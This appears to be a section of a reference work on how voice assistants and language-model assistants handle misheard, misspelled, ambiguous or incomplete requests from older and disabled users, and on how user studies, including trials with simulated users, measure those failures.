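People in laboratory studies use a system for an hour or two, which is too short to show whether they learn to avoid its mistakes. For *Situated Understanding of Errors in Older Adults' Interactions with Voice Assistants*, Mahmood, Wang and Huang (2024) put Amazon Echo speakers in 15 homes for four weeks. The 19 residents were aged 66 to 94. Amazon's logs leave out many failed attempts, so the researchers built a recorder that started when the speaker's light came on and ran until ten seconds after it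 went off.

This was the older Alexa, without a language model. Of 2,552 exchanges, 632 went wrong, or about one in four.

| What went wrong | Errors | Fixed on the next try |
|---|---|---|
| Alexa captured the words but misread the intent | 204 | 27% |
| Alexa captured the words but couldn't fulfil the request | 130 | 11% |
| Alexa gave no response or had a technical fault | 72 | 19% |
| Alexa missed, cut off or misheard the speech, or started by mistake | 154 | 32% |
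| The user said the wrong wake word or didn't finish | 72 | 39% |

Mistakes about intent outnumbered all speech recognition errors combined, and only 40 errors came from wrongly transcribed words. Reminders are a good example, because they seem simple and people have good reason to depend on them. Of 251 exchanges about reminders, 88 failed, and in 69 of those the user was trying to stop a ringing reminder. People said "Thank you" or "I got it" instead of Alexa's commands, "Stop" or "Cancel". One woman said "I took my medicine" twice, then "Cancel medicine", which Alexa treated as a request to delete a calendar event. The reminder stopped only when she said "Cancel the alert".

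Failures often led to further failures. Grouping each error with the failed attempts to fix it gives 346 problems. Participants solved 107 of these with one retry and another 53 with more than one, so 186 remained unsolved, including 108 that they didn't try to fix. One man asked about the education or background of Joe Biden's father in four different ways without getting an answer. Earlier in the conversation, Alexa had misheard "Joe Biden's family" as "virus family" and read out a description of a virus.

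The error rate stayed between 20% and 30% in all four weeks, and participants got no better at recovering from errors. They mostly repeated the command, which can help if Alexa misheard it but is unlikely to help if it heard the words correctly but misinterpreted the request. One participant said, "you have to say the same thing in 50 million ways". Alexa tried to repair the conversation after fewer than 5% of errors, for example by asking the user to complete an unfinished request. Its attempts succeeded more often than the users' own, but unfinished requests may be easier to repair than other errors.

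Mahmood and colleagues found that four weeks of practice was not enough to compensate for a system that accepted only certain phrases. They had no younger comparison group, so their results don't show that older people encountered more errors than others would have.

From the third week, participants could also talk to GPT-3.5 through an Alexa add-on. Only four households used it, mostly on the first day, and others said opening it was too complicated. Of the 64 exchanges with it, 69% succeeded, compared with 57% of ordinary questions to Alexa. Most of the remaining errors came from the software around the model. For example, one woman said "nothing else, thank you" when she had finished, but the add-on kept going until she said "Alexa, stop".

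A current assistant built on a language model should understand "I took my medicine" when a medicine reminder is ringing, as long as the developer passes the reminder to the model. It should also handle the question about Biden's father. But a better language model alone won't help if the device stops listening while someone is searching for a word. Nor will it help people who call the device "Alexis", as participants did 49 times, because the device ignores the request and the model never receives it.

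### Speech that the assistant can't make out

Older adults in the home study had more trouble with Alexa misinterpreting their requests than with it mishearing their words. Assistants often fail to recognize the words of people with *dysarthria*, a disorder that weakens or disrupts control of the muscles used in speech. Its causes include cerebral palsy, Parkinson's disease and stroke.

Alsayegh and Masood tested eight commercial services in September 2025 on 732 recorded phrases from eight speakers with dysarthria. Four were ordinary speech recognisers and four were language models that accept audio directly. The table shows the share of words each service got wrong, averaged over the phrases.

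| Severity | Speakers | Lowest error rate | Highest error rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mild | 2 | 0.9% (GPT-4o) | 7.6% (Gemini 2.5 Flash) |
| Moderate | 2 | 17.7% (Whisper) | 31.6% (Gemini 2.5 Flash) |
| Severe | 4 | 51.8% (AssemblyAI) | 68.8% (Gemini 2.5 Flash) |

The best services handled mild dysarthria about as well as typical speech. At the moderate level, the word error rate was 17.7%. If errors fell on words independently, a six-word command would be transcribed without any error only about 31% of the time. In practice, errors cluster in certain phrases, so more commands would get through intact, but the difficult ones would contain many errors.

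Language models did no better than the ordinary recognisers with severe dysarthria, even though they can use context to fill in unclear words. With half the words wrong, there is little reliable context to use. The OpenAI models also sometimes produced text in a language other than English. Telling GPT-4o to transcribe the English speech word for word lowered its error rate from 60.1% to 52.9%, mainly by preventing this. Similar instructions didn't consistently help the Gemini models and sometimes made them worse.

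Eight speakers are too few to predict how well a service will work for a particular person. Even among the four with severe dysarthria, the average error rate across services ranged from 49% to 78%. The test also left out phrases of one or two words, such as "lights off". A system that only has to choose among a few such commands may do better than one that must transcribe any sentence. The services have probably changed since 2025, and a newer one may well narrow the gap at the moderate level. For severe dysarthria, the results suggest that a stronger language model won't be enough unless the system also gets better at recognising the sounds.

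#### Deaf and hard-of-hearing users

Recognition also varies widely among deaf people who speak. *Deaf and Hard of Hearing Access to Intelligent Personal Assistants* (DeVries, Okosi and colleagues, 2026) reports on 20 deaf and hard-of-hearing people who used an Amazon Echo Show, a smart speaker with a screen that displayed captions. Alexa made no recognition errors for half of them. For another eight, it got between 0.6% and 31% of the words wrong. It couldn't understand the remaining two, who often couldn't even wake the device.

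Some participants had long avoided voice assistants because they assumed the devices wouldn't understand them, and were surprised when every command worked. Another said his hearing colleagues had always understood him, but Alexa didn't. An average error rate would hide this difference between participants.

DeVries and colleagues also tested two alternatives. In one, a researcher in another room watched the participant on video and repeated each command to Alexa in clearer speech, to show how well software that does this might work. In the other, participants built a command on a touchscreen by choosing from options that GPT-4o suggested, such as "Set", then "Set a timer", then a length of time.

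Usability ratings didn't differ significantly between the three methods. Nine participants found touch the easiest, seven preferred their own speech and four the repeated speech. The repeated commands were delayed, which left some people wondering whether to say them again. With touch, each choice took about two seconds to load, the options changed places, and the exact value a person wanted was sometimes missing. More than half disliked touch as an alternative to speech, and several pointed out that they need their hands free when cooking. Faster models would shorten the wait, but touch would still require a free hand. Most participants were very interested in an assistant that recognises sign language.

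### When the wrong word is correctly spelled

Aphasia can affect the choice of words as well as their spelling and pronunciation. Mao and colleagues interviewed a woman who had said Monday when she wanted to meet on Wednesday. She described feeling guilty about such mistakes and afraid of making them. If she made the same mistake when asking an assistant to move an appointment, the request would be clear and correctly spelled but would name the wrong day.

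A better model couldn't detect this from the words alone. The assistant could repeat the day and date before acting, or point out a clash with the calendar, but both checks work only if the user notices the mistake. Confirmation can also fail because people are tired of explaining. Another participant said that after several failed attempts to make himself understood, he would give up or agree with the other person, even if that wasn't what he meant. In terms of the cost rule, each time the assistant repeats a question, his reply is less likely to settle it. Showing pictures or a short list may work better than asking a third yes-or-no question.

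Eight people with aphasia tried prototypes that ran on GPT-3.5 and other OpenAI models. One prototype marks misspelled, unfinished or out-of-place words in different colours and offers three replacements for each. The user chooses, which avoids silent correction but helps only if the right word is on the list.

| What the participant wrote | What they meant | What the prototype offered |
|---|---|---|
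| Michelle thnk you the diner last niht | Thank you for treating me to dinner last night | "restaurant", "cafe" or "eatery" for "diner" |
| I went to Balti | I went to Baltimore | "Lahore", "Gilgit" or "Karachi" |
| I fel hapy for baseball | I am happy about baseball | "feel" or "fall" for "fel" |

In the first example, the prototype kept "diner", a real word that fits a message about an evening out, and produced "Michelle thank you at the diner last night". The spelling is correct, but the reason for the thanks is lost. The second suggestion is odd unless the model took "Balti" as the region in northern Pakistan, and the user more likely hadn't finished the word. A current model would probably get both right, since "diner" is a common misspelling of "dinner" and an American user is more likely to have visited Baltimore.

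The third example is different because the model's first suggestion, "feel", was a reasonable correction. The participant rejected it because she worried that people would confuse it with "fall" and call an ambulance, and she preferred "I am". A stronger model could offer that wording, but it would need information about how listeners usually misunderstand her.

Checking each word took effort. The woman who saw the sundae said, "Many steps is tiring, but necessary." Others said they couldn't stop to check a screen during a family conversation. Researchers operated the prototypes over video calls while participants spoke or typed, so the study doesn't show how long people would take on their own.

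### Misspelled requests from people with disabilities

The aphasia examples are unusual because people with a language impairment wrote them, while the large tests, such as HIVE and MulTypo, use generated errors. The survey *Misspellings in Natural Language Processing* (2025) found only a few papers that test large language models on misspellings, and reports that performance dropped in every model tested.

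Studies of how models handle prompts misspelled by people with dyslexia are hard to find. The closest work, *LaMPost* (2022), presents an AI-assisted email-writing tool for adults with dyslexia. The errors people with dyslexia make may differ from those in the tests, because someone who is unsure of a spelling may write a word as it sounds or choose another real word, and may repeat the same error throughout a message. A typing slip usually affects only one use of a word.

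The number of errors may also matter. In the message to Michelle, three of the seven words are wrong and several others are missing. That is far above the 12% at which HIVE's models began to lose accuracy, although stronger models can probably handle more. *Typoglycemia under the Hood* (2025) reports that GPT-4 was the most robust of the older models in earlier tests and came close to human tolerance of misspellings. But people who can read a friend's misspelled message often know the friend and the situation. A message like "I fel hapy" doesn't always contain enough to work out what the writer meant, so to test an assistant fairly, researchers would need to collect real messages and ask each writer.

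## How user studies measure the handling of such requests

Tests with generated errors, such as HIVE, measure how often a misspelling changes a model's answer. They don't show whether a person would notice the change, reword the request or give up. To find that out, researchers have to give people a goal, watch them ask an assistant for help and check the outcome.

### Setting up a study

Researchers first need to know how people phrase their requests. People who have learned a system's commands tend to use them, so many researchers begin with a Wizard-of-Oz study, in which a researcher poses as the software. One such study produced Savant's 145 test commands. Kodandaram, Uckun and colleagues (2024), in *Enabling Uniform Computer Interaction Experience for Blind Users through Large Language Models*, labelled each command with the control and value that the speaker wanted, which gave them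 an answer key for testing the finished software. A weakness of the method is that the researcher understands more than software does, so participants may speak more freely than they would to a product that has often failed them.

Researchers can also study the logs of a working service. *Demographics, Clinical Content, Use Patterns, and Care-Seeking Intent* covers 116,890 completed sessions on Symptomate, a public website that assesses symptoms, from January to August 2025. Visitors could choose a structured questionnaire or a chat run by a language model. The logs record the number of questions, the session length, the advice and the kind of care that users said they would seek. They don't record what was actually wrong with each user, so researchers can't use them to check whether the advice was right. Because visitors chose the version themselves, any difference in results between the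 two may be due to differences between the people who chose them.

The next step is to choose tasks without giving participants the wording, since people told to "set the margins to narrow" will probably repeat that phrase. Liang, Liu and colleagues (2025) avoided this with video in *HandProxy*, which tests a system for controlling a hand in a virtual room by speaking. Participants watched a clip of the hand doing something, such as grabbing a peach, and then had to make it do the same. For harder tasks they saw only a picture of the result, so they also had to decide how many steps to ask for. During practice, the 20 participants produced an average of 32 different wordings per task, including "pink fruit" for the peach.

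A study also needs a comparison. Each participant in the Savant study used all three tools, so differences between people mattered less, and the researchers rotated the order so that practice wouldn't favour one tool. Having everyone use every tool suits small groups, but a frustrating hour with one tool can affect people's opinion of the next. With enough people, researchers can assign each person to one tool at random. If one group keeps its usual tools, the study can also show whether the assistant helps.

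Finally, researchers decide whether to wait for errors or plant them. Natural errors are realistic, but one participant may make ten and another none, whereas planted errors give researchers control. Galbraith and Gómez i Martínez (2023), in *An Analysis of Dialogue Repair in Virtual Voice Assistants*, began ordinary requests to Siri and Google Assistant and ended them with an unintelligible phrase. Siri replied, "Who would you like to call?" when asked to call someone with a garbled name. Google Assistant gave directions to the user's home when asked the way to a garbled street. The test was small and covered older assistants. It also had no users who were trying to get somewhere, so it couldn't measure whether someone would have caught the mistake before setting off.

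### An early experiment with spoken requests

Allen, Miller and colleagues (1996), in *A Robust System for Natural Spoken Dialogue*, varied the error rate by having people either speak or type their requests. After a 2.4-minute tutorial, sixteen computer science undergraduates planned train routes with a system called TRAINS-95. Each did five tasks, alternating between speech and keyboard for the first four and choosing either one for the fifth. The speech recogniser got about 30% of words wrong, while typing errors affected about 5%. When a request was ambiguous, the system guessed and relied on the user to correct it.

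Allen and colleagues measured how long each task took and how good the plan was, judged by the trains' travel time. People using speech took 68% as long as they did with the keyboard, and their plans were about as good. On average, the extra errors with speech did not seem to make the results worse.

Participants missed the goal in 7 of the 80 tasks, and all 7 were spoken. Since 12 of the 16 participants chose speech for the last task, 44 tasks were spoken and 36 typed, so about one spoken task in six failed. In three of the seven failures, the participant misunderstood what the system had done and stopped, believing the task was finished. In the other four, recognition errors led the system to treat the rejection of a route as approval, and it then treated the corrections as extensions that carried the train past its destination.

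The experiment can't separate the effect of errors from the other differences between speaking and typing. Speaking is usually faster, which may have hidden some of the time people lost to misunderstandings.

### What each measure captures

The TRAINS-95 results depend on the measure, as do those of most studies of assistants. The table covers the common measures.

| Measure | Definition | What it misses |
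|---|---|---|
| First-attempt success | Share of tasks completed after the user's first wording, with no repeat or rewording | Whether a failure took seconds to fix or was impossible to fix |
| Eventual completion | Share of tasks completed within the time or number of tries allowed | The effort involved, and the point at which people would give up at home |
| Attempts per command | Commands given, divided by commands carried out correctly | The harm that a wrong attempt did |
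| Time | Time until the user finishes or gives up | Whether the result was right |
| Wrong actions | Number of actions the user didn't want | How serious each one was, and whether the user noticed |
| Questions asked | Number of clarifying questions | Whether the questions were necessary and easy to answer |
| Single Ease Question (SEQ) | One rating after each task, from 1 (hard) to 7 (easy) | What made the task hard, and errors the user didn't notice |
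| NASA-TLX | Ratings of mental, physical and time demand, performance, effort and frustration, combined into a score from 0 to 100 | Which moment in the session caused the workload |

Researchers need to decide in advance how a clarifying question affects first-attempt success. If a user says "move my appointment" and then answers the assistant's question about which one, the task should count as a success because the user hasn't repeated or reworded anything. If it counted as a failure, an assistant that guessed at random would outscore one that asked sensibly. But an assistant could also score high by asking about everything, so researchers need to report the number of questions alongside the score.

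A count of wrong actions is more useful if it separates kinds of mistake. A 2021 study of Siri and Google Assistant by Motta and Quaresma, as summarised by Galbraith and Gómez i Martínez, found 40 cases where the assistant did a different task and 33 where it put wrong details into an appointment. A wrong detail is probably harder to spot, because the assistant appears to have done what the user asked.

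The two rating scales measure how the work felt. In the Savant study, participants gave tasks an average SEQ rating of 2 with the JAWS screen reader alone, 5.6 with AccessBolt and 6.57 with Savant. Their NASA-TLX scores, where lower means less work, were 49.9, 28.9 and 16.2. The Savant rating is close to the maximum, yet participants completed only half of the Savant tasks on the first attempt. They were comparing Savant with a method that had mostly failed, so a good rating doesn't mean that misunderstandings were rare.

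Either software or the user can judge whether a task succeeded. Software can, for instance, compare a database with the state it should have reached. The two judgements often disagree. In *Mind the Sim2Real Gap in User Simulation for Agentic Tasks*, Zhou, Sun and colleagues (2026) had people use a customer-service assistant and then rate the result. Of the conversations that failed the automatic check, users rated 70.6% successful. Of those that passed, they rated 33% unsuccessful or only partly successful. The automatic check can't tell a failure from a correct refusal of something the shop's rules forbid, and the test used in the study has known faults in its tasks and scoring. Users can be wrong too, as the TRAINS-95 participants who stopped too early were. Recording both judgements reveals cases where the user believes a wrong result is right.

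### Recovering from a misunderstanding

HandProxy uses GPT-4o, now an old model, to turn each spoken command into movements of a virtual hand. In its user study, students aged 18 to 31 gave 781 commands. The system carried out 717 of them correctly (91.8%), an average of 1.09 attempts per success. All participants eventually completed every task.

Liang and colleagues report that one more attempt resolved 85.5% of the errors, two more resolved 12.7% and three more resolved 1.8%. These percentages fit 55 separate problems, of which 47 took one more attempt, seven took two and one took three. That accounts for all 64 failed commands (47 + 14 + 3). By this count, 662 of the 717 commands that eventually worked, or 92%, worked the first time.

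Thirteen HandProxy participants said they recovered by rewording the command, three by repeating it and three by splitting it into smaller steps. The older adults with Alexa speakers at home mostly repeated themselves, with far less success. Part of the reason is probably that HandProxy accepts many wordings, so a new one may well work. It also displays the words it recognised, so users can see whether the error was in recognising the command or in interpreting it.

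The 64 failures were of two kinds, which the number of attempts per command doesn't distinguish. In 40 cases, HandProxy did nothing and asked the user to try again, usually because it couldn't identify the object. In the other 24, it did the wrong thing. When one participant said "turn the volume slider to maximum", the hand made a twisting movement because of the word "turn". When another asked it to "pinch the resize button and pull it to the right", HandProxy treated the pull as a separate action, which cancelled the pinch. In a virtual room, both mistakes delayed the user by a few seconds. For an assistant that could send a message to the wrong person, whether it did nothing or did the wrong thing would matter much more than the number of attempts.

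The study's conditions made errors easier to recover from. Participants had already practised each kind of task on another object, and they could see immediately when the hand went wrong. Someone who asks for a reminder may discover the error only when it fails to ring. Liang and colleagues also left out commands in which people misspoke or misunderstood the task. That makes sense for judging the software, but a study of imperfect requests would need those commands.

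### How much a small study can show

Many studies with disabled participants are small because suitable people are hard to recruit. Savant's participants completed 11 of 22 tasks on the first attempt and 18 of 22 in the end. The true rates for other people and tasks could be quite different, and a 95% confidence interval gives a range for them. If researchers repeated a study many times and calculated the interval in the same way each time, about 95% of the intervals would contain the true rate. Wilson's method suits small samples. With p as the observed share, n as the number of tasks and z = 1.96, the interval is

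(p + z²/2n ± z√(p(1 − p)/n + z²/4n²)) / (1 + z²/n)

For 11 of 22, p is 0.5 and the formula gives (0.587 ± 0.226) / 1.175, or about 31% to 69%, so Savant might understand a first command anywhere from just under a third to just over two thirds of the time. For 18 of 22 it gives (0.905 ± 0.183) / 1.175, or about 61% to 93%. AccessBolt's interval, for 14 of 22 tasks completed, is 43% to 80%, which overlaps heavily with Savant's. Savant was clearly faster, but the evidence that people complete more tasks with it than with AccessBolt is weak.

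Even these ranges are probably too narrow. The formula assumes that each task is an independent piece of evidence, but one person's tasks tend to go well or badly together. Someone whose accent confuses the speech recogniser will have trouble with every command. Statisticians allow for this by reducing n to an effective sample size:

effective n = n / (1 + (m − 1)ρ)

Here m is the number of tasks per person, and ρ measures how alike one person's results are, from 0 (no more alike than those of different people) to 1 (identical). If each of the 11 participants did two tasks and ρ were 0.5, the 22 tasks would give about as much information as 15 independent ones, and the interval for first attempts would widen to 27–73%.

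The effect grows with the number of tasks per person. HandProxy's 781 commands came from only 20 people, about 39 each. Treating the commands as independent gives an interval of about 90% to 94% for its accuracy. With a ρ of only 0.05, they would carry as much information as about 269 independent commands, and the interval would be 88% to 95%. The values of ρ are illustrative, since neither paper reports it. Repeated tasks do help when each person tries two tools, because comparing the tools within each person cancels out most of the differences between people. But more tasks from the same 20 students can't show how well HandProxy works for people unlike them.

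### The Oxford trial

Bean, Payne and colleagues (2026) ran a much larger study, led by the University of Oxford, to test whether language models help people decide what to do about a medical problem. For *Reliability of LLMs as medical assistants for the general public*, they recruited 1,298 adults in the UK. Three doctors wrote ten scenarios and agreed on the right level of care for each, on a five-step scale from self-care to calling an ambulance. Four other doctors, who hadn't seen those answers, listed the conditions that might explain the symptoms. In one scenario, a 20-year-old student suddenly gets a very severe headache at the cinema. The scenarios contained irrelevant details, so participants had to work out what to mention.

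The researchers randomly assigned each participant to GPT-4o, Llama 3 or Command R+, or to a control group that could use whatever they normally would at home, mostly a search engine or a trusted website such as the NHS's. Participants worked through up to two scenarios each, which gave 600 responses per group. They chose a level of care and named the conditions they had considered. The researchers counted an answer as right if it named at least one condition on the doctors' list, even if the participant misspelled it.

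Given the full text of the scenarios, the models named a relevant condition in 94.9% of cases on average. Participants who used the same models did so in less than 34.5% of cases, and the control group's odds of naming one were 1.76 times as high as theirs. The models alone chose the right level of care 56.3% of the time. Participants who used them did so less than 44.2% of the time, no better than the control group.

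The conversations show where the help got lost:

| Model | Named a relevant condition, given the full scenario | Named one while talking to a participant |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 94.7% | 65.7% |
| Llama 3 | 99.2% | 67.0% |
| Command R+ | 90.8% | 73.2% |

Some of the loss occurred before the model could answer. Bean and colleagues read 30 transcripts and found that in 16 of them the first message gave only part of the necessary information. In seven of those, the participant mentioned more symptoms later, either on their own or because the model asked. One participant given the gallstones scenario never said where the pain was, how bad it was or how often it came.

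In the headache scenario, two participants told GPT-4o about a terrible headache, a stiff neck and sensitivity to light. The model told the first to lie down in a dark room and correctly told the second to seek emergency care. Bean and colleagues present this as inconsistency. The messages were very similar, but only the second participant mentioned that the headache came on suddenly. Like many everyday requests, the first message was incomplete, and the model might have settled the matter by asking whether the headache started suddenly.

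The rest of the loss came afterwards. The models suggested an average of 2.21 conditions per conversation, and 34.0% of these were right. Of the conditions in participants' final answers, 38.7% were right, so participants were barely better than chance at picking the good suggestions. A model that asked more questions would still have to make clear which of its suggestions to take seriously.

Comparing participants with the models alone exaggerates the loss somewhat, because the models received a complete, well-written case that no patient would type. Participants also named only 1.33 conditions on average, and someone can choose the right care without naming the illness. Neither point affects the comparison with the control group, which had the same scenarios and questions. A more serious limitation is that participants were acting out a written case. Someone with a real headache can answer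 questions that the script doesn't cover, but may also be frightened or in a hurry.

#### Neither exam questions nor simulated patients predicted the results

Bean and colleagues checked whether cheaper tests would have predicted participants' scores. They gave the models 236 medical exam questions about the same conditions. The models' exam scores were higher than participants' scores for naming conditions in all 30 combinations of model and scenario, and higher than their scores for choosing care in 26 of the 30. In several cases, the model scored above 80% on the exam questions while participants scored below 20%.

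The researchers then repeated the experiment with GPT-4o playing the patient. The simulated patients chose the right care 57.3% of the time and named a relevant condition 60.7% of the time, both well above the rates for real participants. Their results were also far too uniform. In 26 of the 30 combinations of model and scenario, all ten simulated patients chose the right care or none did. On scenarios where simulated patients did better, real participants did only slightly better at choosing care and no better at naming conditions. These correlations are imprecise because there were only ten scenarios per model, but the difference in average scores is large.

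#### Newer models

The researchers collected their data in 2024, and all three models in the trial are now old. Current models have more medical knowledge and are probably better at interpreting incomplete descriptions, but trials of this size that test them with the public are hard to find. In a smaller clinic study, one of Google's newer chatbots took medical histories from 98 real patients. According to Live Well News' *Google's AI chatbot took medical histories from 98 real patients* (2026), the doctors watching never had to stop a conversation for the preset safety reasons, though they corrected or added to as many as six. Google's parent company funded the study, which took place at one hospital and had no comparison group.

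In *Clinical accuracy, safety, triage, and test-retest consistency of general-purpose large language models*, GPT-5.5 gave the most acceptable answers of three models to written questions about breathing problems, but all three still made major safety errors. No patients took part, so the study couldn't measure how the models would handle information that patients leave out.

### Simulated users against real ones

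Most of the experiments on clarifying questions used a language model to simulate the user. Simulated users cost little, don't get tired, and let a researcher test every assistant with exactly the same user. In 2026, several teams compared simulated users with people.

Zhou, Sun and colleagues had 451 people act as airline or shop customers in 165 tasks from τ-bench, a widely used test of customer-service assistants. They then ran the same tasks with 31 simulated users. The assistant, GPT-5.2 in both cases, succeeded in 63.6% of tasks with people and in up to 77.8% with simulated users.

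The customers simulated by GPT-4o were easier to serve than real ones. Only 1.0% of their messages were short, compared with 29.0% of people's messages, and 49.0% were polite, compared with 15.3%. They also tended to give all the details at the start. A simulated customer might open with a full name, email address, order number and date, while a real one typically writes something like "Hi, I need help with a return under Sarah". The assistant therefore had to handle missing details less often, although these are among the main difficulties in everyday requests.

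Stronger models weren't reliably better at simulating users. On a combined 0-to-100 scale of resemblance to people, the best model scored 76.0, while separate groups of people scored 92.7 when compared with each other. In a small trial, Zhou and colleagues told GPT-5 mini how real customers behave. Some of its habits became more realistic, but its overall score fell from 70.9 to 64.6.

The gap between simulated and real users also depends on who the real users are. In *Lost in Simulation*, Seshadri, Cahyawijaya and colleagues (2026) tested GPT-4o as the assistant on 18 shopping tasks with participants from the United States, India, Kenya and Nigeria. Among the US participants, the assistant succeeded 50.6% of the time with speakers of Standard American English and 39.4% with speakers of African American Vernacular English. Among those aged 55 and over, the figures were 52.1% and 33.4%, although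 the second group had only 22 people. Simulated users matched the results for speakers of African American Vernacular English much less closely than those for speakers of Standard American English, so a test that relied on simulated users would have hidden most of this difference.

Seshadri and colleagues also found that simulated users made the hardest tasks look too hard and some moderate ones too easy. Part of this may come from sorting tasks by how often the assistant had succeeded in five simulated runs, since a task that failed all five by bad luck will usually look easier when tried again. The difference between dialects doesn't have this problem, because both groups did the same tasks.

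One study examined the causes of failure in 45 failed conversations with simulated users and 45 with real people. With simulated users, the assistant alone caused about half of the failures and the user 40%. With real people, the user alone caused 62%, the assistant about a quarter, and both together 11%.

Real users gave ambiguous requests, misunderstood the task or did only part of it more often than simulated users did. A developer who tested only with simulated users would see too few unclear requests and would concentrate on the assistant's mistakes in carrying out clear ones.

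Some simulated users behave realistically in particular respects. Huang (2026), in *Do Simulated Users Push Back Like Real Users?*, took real conversations in which the assistant had challenged or endorsed something the user said, and had language models write the user's next message. Real users objected after 20.5% of challenges and 8.2% of endorsements. One GPT-based simulated user objected after 27.1% of each. Another GPT-based one and two based on Claude came close to the real pattern. Researchers therefore need to check each simulated user against real people on the behaviour that matters to their study.

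Zhou and colleagues recommend comparing assistants broadly with simulated users, then repeating a smaller set of tasks with people to see whether the ranking holds. This is sensible, but their main comparison and that of Seshadri and colleagues each used one assistant. These comparisons show that simulated users give the wrong success rate, but not how often they would lead researchers to choose the wrong assistant.

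### A study that separates the three difficulties

None of these studies varies spelling, ambiguity and the number of tasks independently. The study sketched below, which is original to this reference, would do so.

Participants type requests to an assistant that manages a calendar and reminders. They get each goal as a picture, for example an arrow that moves an appointment from Thursday to Tuesday, so that the instructions don't supply the words. Each difficulty has two versions:

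| Difficulty | Easy version | Hard version |
|---|---|---|
| Spelling | A hidden person corrects the message before the assistant receives it | Software adds one or two typing errors taken from real messages |
| Ambiguity | The calendar holds one appointment | The calendar holds two similar appointments |
| Number of tasks | The picture shows one change | The picture shows two changes |

This gives 2 × 2 × 2 = 8 combinations. Changing the calendar makes "move my appointment to Tuesday" clear or ambiguous without changing its wording. Some participants will remove the ambiguity by writing "my Thursday appointment", so the researchers should also record which messages were actually ambiguous. Participants see only their own wording, and the researchers explain the altered spelling afterwards.

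After each task, the researchers compare the calendar with the goal and ask the participant whether the assistant did what they wanted. They also count attempts, wrong actions and questions. If the participant says the calendar is right when it is wrong, the researchers report this separately as an unnoticed error.

The main question is whether the difficulties make each other worse. The measure of interaction used for typing errors and second-language English works here too. Suppose first-attempt success is 95% for clear, correctly spelled requests, 92% with misspellings, 70% with ambiguity and 55% with both. The separate losses are 3 and 25 points, and the combined loss is 40, so

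δ = (3 + 25) − 40 = −12

The combination would lower the score by 12 points more than the two difficulties would separately, perhaps because a misspelled name makes it harder for the assistant to detect that two appointments match the request.

Measuring an interaction takes many more participants than measuring the effect of one difficulty. With 60 participants doing two tasks in each combination, the study has 960 tasks. If about three quarters succeed and the tasks are independent, the margin of error is about 5.5 percentage points for the effect of ambiguity alone and about 11 for its interaction with spelling. A true δ of −12 would therefore be only just distinguishable from zero. Halving the interaction's margin would take 240 participants.

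Planted errors can't replace the real errors of people with dyslexia, aphasia or a motor impairment, or reproduce the experience of using a screen reader. These participants should use their own equipment and spelling, and confirm afterwards what each message meant. The researchers should publish these participants' results separately, since an average over everyone would mostly describe the people who have the least trouble. Testing simulated users on the same eight combinations would then show whether they have trouble with the same requests as people do.
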